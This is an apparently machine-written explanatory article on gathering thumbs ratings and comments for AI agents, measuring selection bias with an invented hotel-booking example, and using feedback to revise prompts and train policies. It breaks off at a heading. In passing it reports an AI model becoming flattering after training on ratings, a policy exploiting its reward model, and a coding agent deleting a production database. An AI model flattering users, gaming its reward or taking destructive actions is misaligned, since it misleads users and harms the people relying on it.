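# User ratings and comments on AI agents: collecting them, checking them for bias, and using them to improve prompts and policies

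## What ratings and comments on an agent's work are, and what they are used for

User feedback on an AI agent is how people react to the work it did for them. Some click a thumbs up or thumbs down, some write a comment, and many react only through what they do next, such as rephrasing the request or giving up and phoning a human. Developers collect these reactions to see how well an agent is doing, rewrite its instructions and train the model inside it. The reactions cost little to collect and come from the people the agent works for, but they are opinions and can be far from the facts. A developer who treats them as facts can make a product worse. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter people after training that drew partly on thumbs ratings.

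### Agents, traces, prompts and policies

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works towards a goal the user sets, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much the system does between moments of human involvement. A useful working definition for feedback is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a booking system. At each step the model may issue a tool call, which is a written request that ordinary software executes, and then use the result to choose its next step.

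A trace is the stored record of one such session. Anthropic defines it as including the outputs, tool calls, the model's reasoning and intermediate results. Traces get long. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. These contained more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine tool calls per message.

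The quickest way to change what an agent does is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. The prompt for a hotel-booking agent, for example, might require it to repeat the date and price to the customer before it pays. An edit takes minutes and doesn't change the model itself.

Training changes the model, which people who train models often call a policy. In reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), a policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action. For an agent, the situation is the trace so far and the action is the next message or tool call. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and nobody can read millions of attempts, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good people would find an output, and use its prediction as the score. The Qwen Team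 (2026), Alibaba's model developers, write in *The Verification Horizon* that a trained reward model can score any number of attempts with almost no added effort. But they also write that it is a single fixed approximation of people's varied and only partly stated wishes, and that a policy that keeps improving learns to exploit the difference between the approximation and the wishes.

### How rating an agent differs from rating a chat answer

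Someone who asks a chatbot to reword a sentence can see all of the work and judge it directly. An agent's final message is a report on work done elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a chat bubble, which conveys a result, with an agent's interface, which has to convey a process, such as a twenty-step research task that involves browsing, running code and writing up. A thumbs down on that task doesn't show which step went wrong, and the mistake may have been in the third step even if the seventeen steps that built on it were done correctly.

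The user also cannot see most of the agent's steps. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent queried the mail system, that the system returned three messages, and that the messages concern the deadline. The report would read the same if any of these were false.

How much a user sees depends on the product as well as on the model. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 documented incidents and concluded that what a person can notice, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does before involving them again, which whoever deploys the agent decides. In one of their cases, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Users also give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic found that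 new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session users did so in more than 40%. The median stretch of work lasted 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If a user comes back after that long to a tidy summary, their rating largely reflects the summary.

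Some results of an agent's work appear only after the user has rated it. A wrong date in a hotel reservation may surface at the reception desk, weeks after the customer gave a rating. In software the delay can be even longer. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code people had kept from their sessions for known kinds of security flaw. Code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 new flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code written entirely by humans. A programmer who was pleased with the feature that afternoon had no particular reason to notice these flaws. For this reason, Langfuse, a company that makes software for recording traces, shows developers in its *User Feedback* documentation how to attach later events, such as the closing of a support ticket, to the same trace as the original rating.

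### Ratings, comments and behaviour

An explicit rating is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down or a number of stars. Langfuse's *How to set up a user feedback loop for your application* describes such ratings as unambiguous, but rare and skewed towards unhappy users.

A comment is free text in which a user says what was right or wrong. It is more useful to a developer than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone, because a comment like "I asked for the 15th and got the 14th" points to a particular step and a fact that someone can look up in the trace.

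Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from what the user says or does next. Langfuse's examples include copying an answer, editing a drafted reply before sending it, and rephrasing the same question. Amazon Web Services tells agent developers to watch for abandoned tasks, retries and requests for a human. Far more sessions have these signals than have thumbs ratings, but someone has to interpret them. The Qwen Team, for instance, counts it as approval when a programmer accepts a result and goes straight on to a new requirement, and as rejection when the programmer restates the old one. The user's next message can also show what the user wanted, as a comment can. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for more detail. A developer can use that request to train the model to give the detailed answer the first time, instead of only marking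 the short one as bad. The paper's subtitle describes this kind of feedback as a noisy learning signal.

The numbers depend a good deal on how users' messages are interpreted. The Qwen Team had an AI judge, a language model with instructions for scoring, label half a million rounds of conversation between senior engineers and a coding assistant. Leaving aside the opening requests, it labelled 76.6% of the users' messages neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The two studies looked at different groups of programmers and used different rules. The Qwen Team told their judge to choose "neutral" whenever it was in doubt, which must account for at least some of the gap.

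A user's silence is harder to interpret than a rating or a comment. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI judge to annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The judge found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When newer models answered a sample of the same questions, failures were much rarer, but most of them were still silent. A developer who assumes that quiet users are satisfied will therefore miss many failures.

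Ratings also depend on who gives them. An end user wanted the task done, knows what they meant by the request, and usually spends a second or two on the rating. A paid annotator judges other people's sessions using written guidelines, often with the full transcript, and has to guess what the user wanted. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) compared the two groups' ratings of assistants that talk people through recipes and home repairs. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.59 among annotators but only 0.22 between annotators and users, and the annotators were stricter. To some extent the two groups are answering different questions, so an annotator's score is not simply a more careful version of the user's.

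### Three uses

The least demanding use of ratings is monitoring quality. A developer tracks the weekly share of thumbs up, looks for a drop after a change, and reads the traces that got a thumbs down. Skewed ratings can still work for this if the skew stays roughly constant, because a sudden drop is worth investigating even if the share itself is not an accurate measure of quality.

To improve a prompt using feedback, someone reads the comments on poorly rated sessions, groups the complaints, edits the system prompt and tests the new version on stored cases before releasing it to users. Langfuse suggests having an agent do much of this work by fetching the last week's badly rated traces, clustering the failures and proposing a prompt change for the two biggest clusters.

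The third use is training the policy. Databricks' *Collect user feedback*, another vendor's documentation, lists it alongside monitoring and building test sets. The Qwen Team trained a model directly on users' labelled reactions, without a reward model. It solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, while a version trained on the same kind of conversations without regard to users' reactions solved 54.2%. A policy can evidently learn from user reactions, though this case was favourable because the users were senior engineers who could tell whether the code worked.

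A mistaken thumbs up does the least damage on a dashboard, where it is one point in a chart. It does more when it leads to a prompt edit, although a developer at least sees the edit before release. It does the most in training, where thousands of mistaken ratings can teach the model a habit that no one chose.

### Approval and success

Databricks tells its customers that user feedback provides "ground truth" about an application's performance. It does provide ground truth about how users perceive the application, but not about whether the application did the job. Most of the difficulties with user feedback come from confusing the two.

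Success means that the agent did the task as it should have, whatever the user thought of it. Approval is the user's favourable judgment. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends its session with the words "Your flight has been booked". Success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Looking there is an outcome check, a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Such a check can reveal two kinds of rating error. A false approval is a positive rating of an output that failed, and a false rejection is a negative rating of an output that succeeded.

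Raters can often approve of work that failed. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, gave three paid lay raters 150 transcripts of simulated customer-service conversations, while software separately checked whether the agent had done what the customer needed. The raters were satisfied with 40 of the conversations, but 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate across the whole sample. The raters' satisfaction was therefore no help in predicting whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers did not choose the sample to represent everyday traffic, and the raters were judging errands that were not their own, so the result does not estimate how often live users are wrong.

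How users judge an agent's work depends heavily on what they can see. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 characters who asked agents to do things like order food or send an email on replicas of real websites. In 800 runs that failed the outcome check, the simulated users believed the task was done 56% of the time when the agent delivered its work, but only 27% of the time after they saw what had actually changed on the site. Even among the 646 runs that met every requirement, only 62.7% earned the top rating.

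Some of those apparent false approvals were correct, because the outcome check didn't test for what that particular user wanted. For example, a user might have asked the agent to stop at a draft, and the agent did, but the check recorded a failure because it required a sent message.

User ratings are only indirect evidence of whether an agent's task succeeded. The user sees part of the outcome, perhaps the closing message and a confirmation email, but hardly ever the trace. Most users don't rate at all, and those who do choose thumbs up or thumbs down based on what they saw and how the exchange felt. A developer who has only these ratings and wants to know whether the task succeeded has to infer it from them.

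### An invented booking agent

The booking agent below is invented, and so are all its figures. It makes hotel reservations. A customer describes a trip, and the agent searches for rooms, compares prices, reserves one through the hotel's system and writes a confirmation, with two thumbs and a comment box underneath. A session is a success if the hotel's system then holds the reservation the customer asked for. Suppose that someone has established the truth about 10,000 sessions:

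| | Sessions | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 8,000 | 160 | 40 | 7,800 |
| Task failed | 2,000 | 20 | 200 | 1,780 |
| Total | 10,000 | 180 | 240 | 9,580 |

The 20 thumbs up in the row of failures are false approvals, and the 40 thumbs down in the row of successes are false rejections. In ordinary operation the developer sees only the bottom row, which shows 420 ratings, 180 of them positive. The thumbs-up share is 180 ÷ 420, or 42.9%. The agent succeeded in 80% of its sessions, but anyone who took the thumbs-up share for the success rate would conclude that it fails more often than it succeeds.

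## Collecting ratings and comments from an agent's users

The booking agent's 420 ratings came from unlabeled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a confirmation message. Customers could not tell from the screen whether to rate the hotel, the price, the wording of the message or the reservation itself. A developer cannot fix this afterwards, because few customers will remember what they were rating a month earlier.

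For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected the feedback forms of 40 products with generative AI features (eight had none), asked 24 specialists at eBay to evaluate the forms of 12 products, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. eBay funded the work and employs two of the researchers. Most of the products were chatbots, search summaries and text generators rather than agents that carry out long tasks, but users of agents mostly see the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

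### What the user rates

A rating can apply to a single step, one reply or a whole session, and users often can't tell which. In the eBay tests, even when the screen showed a single generated item, some participants thought the thumbs were for rating that item and others thought they were for rating the whole feature. Frik and colleagues recommend naming the object in the label, as in "Share feedback on image". The booking agent's label could be "Rate this booking".

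In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft recommends a feedback control on each output. This works well for search results, which stand alone, but an agent's messages build on each other. In a booking session, a customer could like the agent's question about dates, its list of three hotels and its confirmation, and still end up without a room. Rating each message helps locate a problem, while rating the whole session better indicates whether the agent succeeded.

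Ratings of individual steps would be the most precise, but giving them takes users a lot of effort. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents a display for following long-running agents. Eight people looked up key facts in recorded runs, using both this display and an existing dashboard. They needed 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with the dashboard. Someone who has just used an agent to book a room won't spend 90 seconds finding out what it did in one step in order to rate that step.

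People who work with an agent every day have more reason to give feedback. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a tool that lets users attach notes to particular steps. The tool saves the notes and feeds them to the agent when a similar task comes up, so the people who write them also benefit.

A developer can also ask users about steps before the agent takes them. *DRACULA* (2026) collected 8,310 pieces of feedback on which actions users wanted a research agent to carry out. The paper contrasts this with an earlier set of 1,281 votes on tool calls the agent had already made, such as scraping five web pages. Those votes mainly measure how well the agent executed the calls. Users are usually better able to say what they want done than to judge how well the agent did it.

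For most consumer agents, one rating of the whole session is the sensible default, with an optional way to point at a single message.

### The question and the scale

A customer is the final authority on "Did you like this?" but not on "Was the booking made correctly?", because they can judge the booking only from the confirmation.

It is better to ask about something the customer can check, such as "Are the hotel, dates and price what you asked for?" Offering "I can't tell" alongside yes and no keeps people from guessing. Developers can then rely more on a yes because its meaning is narrow, although it still doesn't verify the outcome. Short labels also influence answers. Frik and colleagues warn that "Helpful" and "Not helpful" may lead users to focus on looks and usefulness rather than problems such as bias.

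A control that users can interpret in two ways can produce misleading data. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an AI system that comments on research papers and lets users mark each comment as resolved. Users did so for 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. The researchers concluded that people also clicked "resolved" to dismiss comments they disagreed with. Counting every click as a success would have credited the system for comments that users had rejected. A separate "dismiss" button would have avoided the confusion.

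The evidence favours thumbs over stars, at least for casual users. Most of the eBay participants preferred thumbs, and one complained that five stars had "too many shades of gray". *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's design guidebook, advises that answer options should not overlap and should cover all useful opinions. It leaves out a middle option because "meh" gives a developer little to act on. Stars can in principle record that a booking was correct but slow, but a thumb with a list of reasons can record this too and also shows what was wrong.

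Thumbs work less well for reporting serious problems. When asked to imagine a harmful output or a technical fault, some eBay participants ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, so Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option. A customer whom the booking agent has charged twice needs a person to fix the error, and will probably contact customer service without using the thumbs. Unless the developer links that complaint to the trace, the session will count as unrated.

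### Reasons and comments

A thumbs down with no explanation could have many causes. In the paper-reviewing system, an AI judge sorted 283 downvoted comments by the likely reason for the downvote. False alarms, nitpicks and unreasonable requests for detail made up 71%. Another 6% came from errors in reading the uploaded file, which better reviewing instructions would not fix.

Frik and colleagues recommend offering six to eight ready-made reasons, with "Other" last, and letting users choose several. Their evaluators had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and some existing forms included puzzling choices such as "Being lazy". Participants liked short, specific labels. Several found "Not what I was looking for" vague, since they had already expressed that with a thumbs down, and were more interested in options like "Left out important info".

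The booking agent could use this list of reasons: wrong dates, wrong hotel or room, wrong price, ignored a request, acted without asking, too slow, unclear message, other. A developer can check most of these in the trace. "Acted without asking" hardly arises with a text generator but matters a great deal for an agent with access to a credit card. Using the same list across a company's products makes them comparable, but a tailored list describes each product's failures better. A developer can get some of both benefits by keeping a few reasons the same everywhere.

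The comment box should let users report things that the list of reasons doesn't cover. Some eBay participants thought the label "Do you have any other feedback?" asked only about problems missing from the list. The researchers suggest "Do you have any additional comments? (Optional)" and a box big enough not to imply a one-line answer. They also advise making reasons and comments clearly optional, because a user who feels obliged to explain may close the form without submitting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

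Users' comments tend to be negative. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), on a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, found 20 negative themes and 13 positive ones in people's written answers, and notes that dissatisfied people are known to comment more. Feedback forms can add to this imbalance. Frik and colleagues found that products almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. About half of their participants thought a list of reasons for praise to choose from would help. It would also help developers distinguish a thumbs up for "correct dates", which is some evidence that a booking succeeded, from one for "friendly tone", which is not.

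### Why useful comments are hard to write

Even with a good form, many people struggle to explain what went wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 users of conversational agents such as ChatGPT. Eleven used them for demanding work like coding and research, and five for everyday questions. The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback:

- Common ground: the system loses track of the goal, and the user restarts the conversation or does the work alone instead of correcting it.
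- Verifiability: checking the output takes too much effort, so the user skims it and lets errors through.
- Communication: the user senses that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the system doesn't ask.
- Informativeness: the system does too much or too little, and the user replies with something as thin as "try again".

Some of the less experienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback at all.

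The team then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with features meant to reduce these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and attach a comment, undo a turn, choose from stored requests, or compare two versions side by side. They could also have the model explain how it had understood them, get advice on a message before sending it, or open a panel where the model asked short questions about a vague complaint. Twenty people each did one writing task in ChatGPT and another in FeedbackGPT, and the researchers coded every message that gave feedback.

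| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Messages that said specifically what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Messages that were clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of the output, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The differences in the first two rows and in length were statistically significant, but the difference in clear wording was not. Length is a weak measure of quality, and some of the extra text may have been quoted, because the interface added highlighted passages to the message. Users' ratings of the output hardly changed, and nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

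The rise in specific messages is the most useful result for developers, because someone can check a specific complaint. But the participants were writing about their own experiences and could see the whole text. If a product hides an agent's tool call, users won't see it even with better commenting tools.

The booking agent could easily use two of these aids. Customers could tap an incorrect date in the confirmation and type the correct one. When a comment is vague, the agent could ask one neutral question, such as "Which part was wrong?"

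### When to ask, and whom

A hotel-booking agent can ask for a rating right after the confirmation, while the customer still remembers the request and is looking at the screen. Asking again after the stay can catch errors that showed up only at the hotel, but by then the customer may be rating the hotel instead of the agent. A developer who asks twice should store the answers separately, because people's opinions of the same work can change.

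Asking for feedback in the middle of a task interrupts the user. Microsoft notes that giving feedback can be disruptive or even dangerous in some settings, such as driving, and Google advises keeping requests few and easy to dismiss. An agent's request for a rating also competes for the user's attention with questions the agent needs answered, such as whether it may make a payment.

Most products collect feedback only from users who volunteer it. This costs nothing and brings in reports of failures no one thought to test for, but Microsoft warns that people with moderate views tend to stay silent. Developers can instead invite a random share of users to respond. Claude Code does something like this with a short survey about how the session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation, customers can set the survey's frequency as a probability between 0 and 1. Many people will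 ignore an invitation too, but the developer knows who received one, which helps later in correcting for uneven response.

People also need a reason to answer. Google says that cash increases the number of responses but attracts only some users and may lower quality. It also warns that users who believe their feedback benefits only the developers may deliberately give bad answers. It recommends telling users what will change, as in "Thanks! Your next run recommendation won't include hills", as long as the product then makes that change.

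Sometimes the person using an agent can't rate the result. If an assistant uses an agent to book a trip for a manager, the assistant knows whether the agent was easy to deal with, but it is the manager who finds out what the hotel room is like.

### Airbnb's support staff

Some companies can ask trained employees instead of customers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system at Airbnb that drafts two replies to a customer's message, using help articles and internal policies. A human support worker decides what to send and answers four questions along the way:

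1. Which draft is better, and is it slightly, clearly or significantly better?
2. Will you use it, and why or why not?
3. Were the documents behind the draft relevant?
4. What information did you need that the system failed to find?

Reviewers and an AI judge then look for contradictions, such as when a worker prefers one draft but sends the other, or calls a policy irrelevant and then relies on it.

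In the trial, 40 workers annotated more than 5,000 live cases, about 11 a day each. The median time per question was between one and two minutes. Airbnb had previously collected labels from stored conversations, using spreadsheets and a labelling tool. Agreement between the labels and what the worker told the customer was higher with live annotation, at 0.832 compared with 0.635 for preferences and 0.923 compared with 0.436 for document relevance. Some of this increase is to be expected, because people who have just written a reply know what they relied on.

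Airbnb then trained its models on each kind of label:

| | Before | Stored-case labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of drafts | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources that staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
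| Correctness of drafts | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels gave the best results on every measure, but labels from stored cases produced a good part of the gain, including 0.033 of the 0.055 improvement in helpfulness. The test cases also came from the live system, which probably favoured the models trained on live labels. The practical gain may have been speed, since an update now takes weeks instead of three months.

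In another comparison, training on strong preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap with cited sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only preferred drafts that workers had also decided to use, helpfulness was 0.718 and the overlap rose to 0.137. Asking workers which draft they preferred and asking whether they would send it evidently produced different information. The second question makes people consider whether they would stand behind the draft in front of a customer.

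The team also used about 2,000 cases to compare answers workers gave during the case with answers they gave afterwards. The timing made little difference for the first three questions. For the question about missing information, agreement was 76.5% during the case and 63.9% afterwards, presumably because people forget what they had to look up.

Customers aren't trained or paid to answer four questions per case, and Zhao and colleagues worry that even staff would tire of them over a longer period. But customers can quickly answer a counterpart to the question about use: "Did you have to contact the hotel to fix anything?"

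### The feedback record

A rating is useful later only if the developer stores it with enough context. Langfuse's example code sends the trace's identifier to the user's browser with the reply. When the user clicks a rating, the browser returns the identifier with a value of 1 or 0 and any comment. The developer can then find the session, but some uses of the rating will require more context.

Suppose the booking agent now has a better form. One customer's complaint might produce this record:

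| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | BK-04417 | Nobody can find the trace or the reservation, so nobody can check the complaint |
| Step rated | 11, the confirmation | A reviewer can't tell whether the customer disliked the confirmation or the earlier list of hotels |
| Prompt version | 23 | A comparison before and after a prompt edit mixes the two prompts |
| Model version | M-7 | The effect of a new model looks like the effect of a new prompt |
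| Question shown | "Is this the booking you asked for?" | Answers to different questions end up in one average |
| Rating | Thumbs down | The session counts as unrated |
| Reason | Wrong dates | Counting date errors means reading every comment |
| Comment | "I asked for the 15th and got the 14th" | The reviewer has no particular fact to compare with the trace |
| Times | Confirmation 14:02, rating 14:03, 2 June | Nobody knows whether the customer judged before or after the stay |
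| Invited or volunteered | Volunteered | The developer can't correct for who chose to respond |
| Notice shown | Version 3 | The developer can't show what the customer agreed to |

With this record, a reviewer can open the trace and compare the date the customer typed with the date the agent sent to the hotel. If the customer typed the 14th, the agent followed the request. If the customer typed the 15th, the reviewer can look for the step where the date changed.

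The record for each invited user should include the probability that the user would be invited. All of the booking agent's ratings so far came from volunteers. If the developer started inviting random customers next month and stored their ratings together with the volunteers' ratings, the thumbs-up share could jump even if the agent hadn't changed.

The developer should also keep records of the 9,580 sessions without a rating, with the same version numbers and a note of whether the customer saw the form. Without these records, the developer can't tell people who declined to rate from people who never had the chance. An empty reason field is also ambiguous, because the customer may have skipped the list or the form may not have had one. Users also misclick. Frik and colleagues recommend letting them withdraw a rating for five to ten seconds after sending it. The record should show any withdrawal.

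### Consent and storage

When users rate a reply, they may also share the conversation it belongs to. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex can opt out of having their content used for training, but if they then rate a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. In its API Playground, a test page for developers, an organisation can enable a thumbs-down button that gives members the option of sharing the conversation up to that point with OpenAI, including uploaded files.

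Anthropic's rules for consumers are similar. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as of August 2026, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. It separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and may use it for research and training. Anthropic's page of the same title for commercial products gives the same storage period for business customers. The company doesn't train on their data by default but may do so when someone clicks one of the buttons, which owners of team and enterprise accounts can switch off.

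*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, used rated conversations to follow trends over time because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones.

Anthropic's feedback data excludes raw content from connectors (links to outside services such as Google Drive) unless it was copied directly into the conversation. This protects private files, but it can also remove the evidence a reviewer needs to judge a rating, especially a rating of an agent. The reviewer may see the agent's summary of a document and the user's thumbs down, but not the document.

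Few users know what data they are sending, or what will happen to it, when they click a feedback button. In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, the form didn't explain what would happen to the feedback. If there was a notice, it usually appeared only after the click, and some products had already sent the vote by then. Many participants expected a thumbs down to include the conversation, but only two mentioned data such as location or purchase history. The researchers recommend a short notice next to the "Submit" button, with a link to a page specifically about feedback.

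Claude Code's session survey collects ratings separately from permission to read transcripts. Answering the survey records only the rating. Anthropic may then ask to look at the session's transcript, and nothing leaves the user's machine at that point unless the user agrees. Anthropic keeps shared transcripts for up to six months and does not train on them. However, a developer can count but not check a rating that comes without a transcript, and users who agree to share may differ from those who refuse.

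Developers who build a booking agent on a commercial API collect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings themselves and have to write their own privacy notice. The notice should cover what a booking trace contains, such as names, travel dates and perhaps the details of a companion who never used the agent.

Terms also change. In an August 2025 version of *Data usage*, Anthropic promised to keep feedback transcripts from Claude Code for only 30 days and not to train generative models on them. By May 2026, the retention period for transcripts sent with the feedback command was five years, and the promise about training no longer appeared in that passage. A developer who makes a similar change needs to know which customers gave feedback under the old notice, and can find out only if each record includes the notice's version.

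## Correcting for who rates and when

The booking agent succeeds in 80% of its sessions, but only 42.9% of its ratings are thumbs up. Much of the difference comes from selection bias, because the sessions customers choose to rate are not representative of all sessions. Customers rated 200 of the 8,000 successful sessions (2.5%) and 220 of the 2,000 failures (11%), so a customer whose booking went wrong was 4.4 times as likely to leave a rating. As a result, failures make up just over half of the ratings, even though they are only a fifth of the sessions.

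### What the thumbs-up share depends on

Five numbers determine the share:

- s, the agent's success rate: 0.80
- a, the chance that a customer rates a success: 0.025
- b, the chance that a customer rates a failure: 0.11
- p, the chance that a rating of a success is a thumbs up: 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80
- q, the chance that a rating of a failure is a thumbs up: 20 ÷ 220 = 0.091

Thumbs-up share = [s × a × p + (1 − s) × b × q] ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

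The numerator is the fraction of all sessions that got a thumbs up, and the denominator is the fraction that got any rating. For the booking agent, this gives (0.016 + 0.002) ÷ (0.020 + 0.022) = 0.018 ÷ 0.042, or 42.9%.

If customers rated successes and failures equally often, a and b would cancel, leaving s × p + (1 − s) × q, which is 65.8%. Selection accounts for 22.9 of the 37.1 points between 42.9% and 80%. The other 14.2 points come from rating error, because customers gave a thumbs down to a fifth of the successes they rated and a thumbs up to a few of the failures.

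a and b affect the share only through their ratio. If both doubled, the developer would have 840 ratings and the share would still be 42.9%. But the ratio can change while the agent stays the same. If a friendlier form made customers with successful bookings twice as likely to rate, the share would rise to 54.8%. If the developer instead kept the old form and raised the success rate from 80% to 90%, the share would rise to 56.7%, which would look almost the same on a dashboard.

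### How many users rate

Ratings are rare in most deployed systems. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding agent at Google. At Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted heart reactions to messages from the Meta AI chatbot, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,000 public conversations with an older chatbot, BlenderBot 3. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns questions from National Health Service staff into searches of patient records. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) examined a month of customer support at a consumer-goods company. Rating was optional in all five systems. By contrast, in the trial described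 in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the organisers asked enrolled users to rate every completed analysis.

| Source | Feedback | How much of it users gave |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Heart reaction | About 0.1% of messages |
| Nam and colleagues | Thumbs | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Xu and colleagues | Thumbs | About 4% of messages, 19% of conversations, 31% of users |
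| Hong and Potteiger | Satisfaction score | 6% of sessions |
| Boyle and colleagues | Thumbs under "Was this useful?" | 13% of chats |
| *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* | Requested rating | 96 ratings for 111 conversations (86.5%) |

The rating rate depends heavily on the unit used to count it. The three BlenderBot figures describe the same ratings, counted by message, by conversation and by user. The booking agent's 4.2% is a rate per session, so it is best compared with Google's 2% of conversations and the support desk's 6% of sessions. The genomics trial shows that people will rate nearly everything if they have signed up to do so, but its participants were a small group of specialists who knew that someone was studying the tool.

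A few enthusiasts may supply many of the ratings. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they used them at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, and the feedback features seemed to appeal more to frequent users and people with a background in AI. Some respondents were recruited on AI forums, so the sample has its own selection bias. Still, a developer should count the customers who gave ratings as well as the ratings. If one travel agent's office supplied 100 of the 420 ratings, its opinions could strongly affect the thumbs-up share.

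### Which way the bias runs

*How do I Make my LLM Chatbot Better?* (zsoenen, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, makes the same point as Langfuse, that unhappy users are often the most likely to respond. BlenderBot's data fit that pattern. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of rated and unrated messages, and their counts imply that users rated about 3.3% of the messages the crowdworkers considered good and 6.8% of the bad ones. About 48% of the ratings were thumbs up, while the crowdworkers considered about 82% of all messages good, a gap of 34 points. According to the formula, the thumbs-up share would have been about 54% if users had rated good and bad messages equally often, so selection explains only about 6 points of the gap. The rest is disagreement between users and crowdworkers about what a good message is, which correcting for selection would not fix.

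At the consumer-goods company, the bias seems to have run the other way. Hong and Potteiger had an AI judge, GPT-4.1, estimate satisfaction on a five-point scale from the transcripts of all 8,880 sessions. Sessions that customers had rated averaged 3.62, and those without a rating averaged 2.91. If these estimates are right, the company's survey overstated satisfaction. However, the researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the estimates, and they could check the judge only against sessions that customers had rated, where its scores correlated with the customers' ratings at 0.65. Most of the rated sessions were text chats, while the full set included phone calls, so the channel may explain part of the difference.

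Very satisfied and very dissatisfied users can also both be over-represented. *Who's in Charge?* raises this possibility for ratings of Claude's replies, much as Microsoft does for feedback in general.

A developer can get a rough idea of which way ratings are biased by comparing raters with silent users on behavior the system records for everyone. The NHS agent gives each user a link to the search results. Users opened it in 83% of the chats they rated positively, 50% of those they rated negatively and 64% of those they didn't rate. The silent users fell between the two groups of raters, which suggests they were neither all content nor all unhappy. The comparison is weak because only 47 chats were rated, and opening a link doesn't show that the results were right. The booking agent's developer could compare how often raters and silent customers cancel within a day or phone the hotel.

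Inferring users' reactions from their messages covers more sessions but doesn't remove selection bias. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the Google developers' prompts and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. They suggest that users must write again to get a bad answer corrected but often have no need to comment on a good one. The method also can't cover the third of conversations that had only one prompt, some of which ended because the user got what they wanted and others because the user gave up.

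### Weighting by customer group

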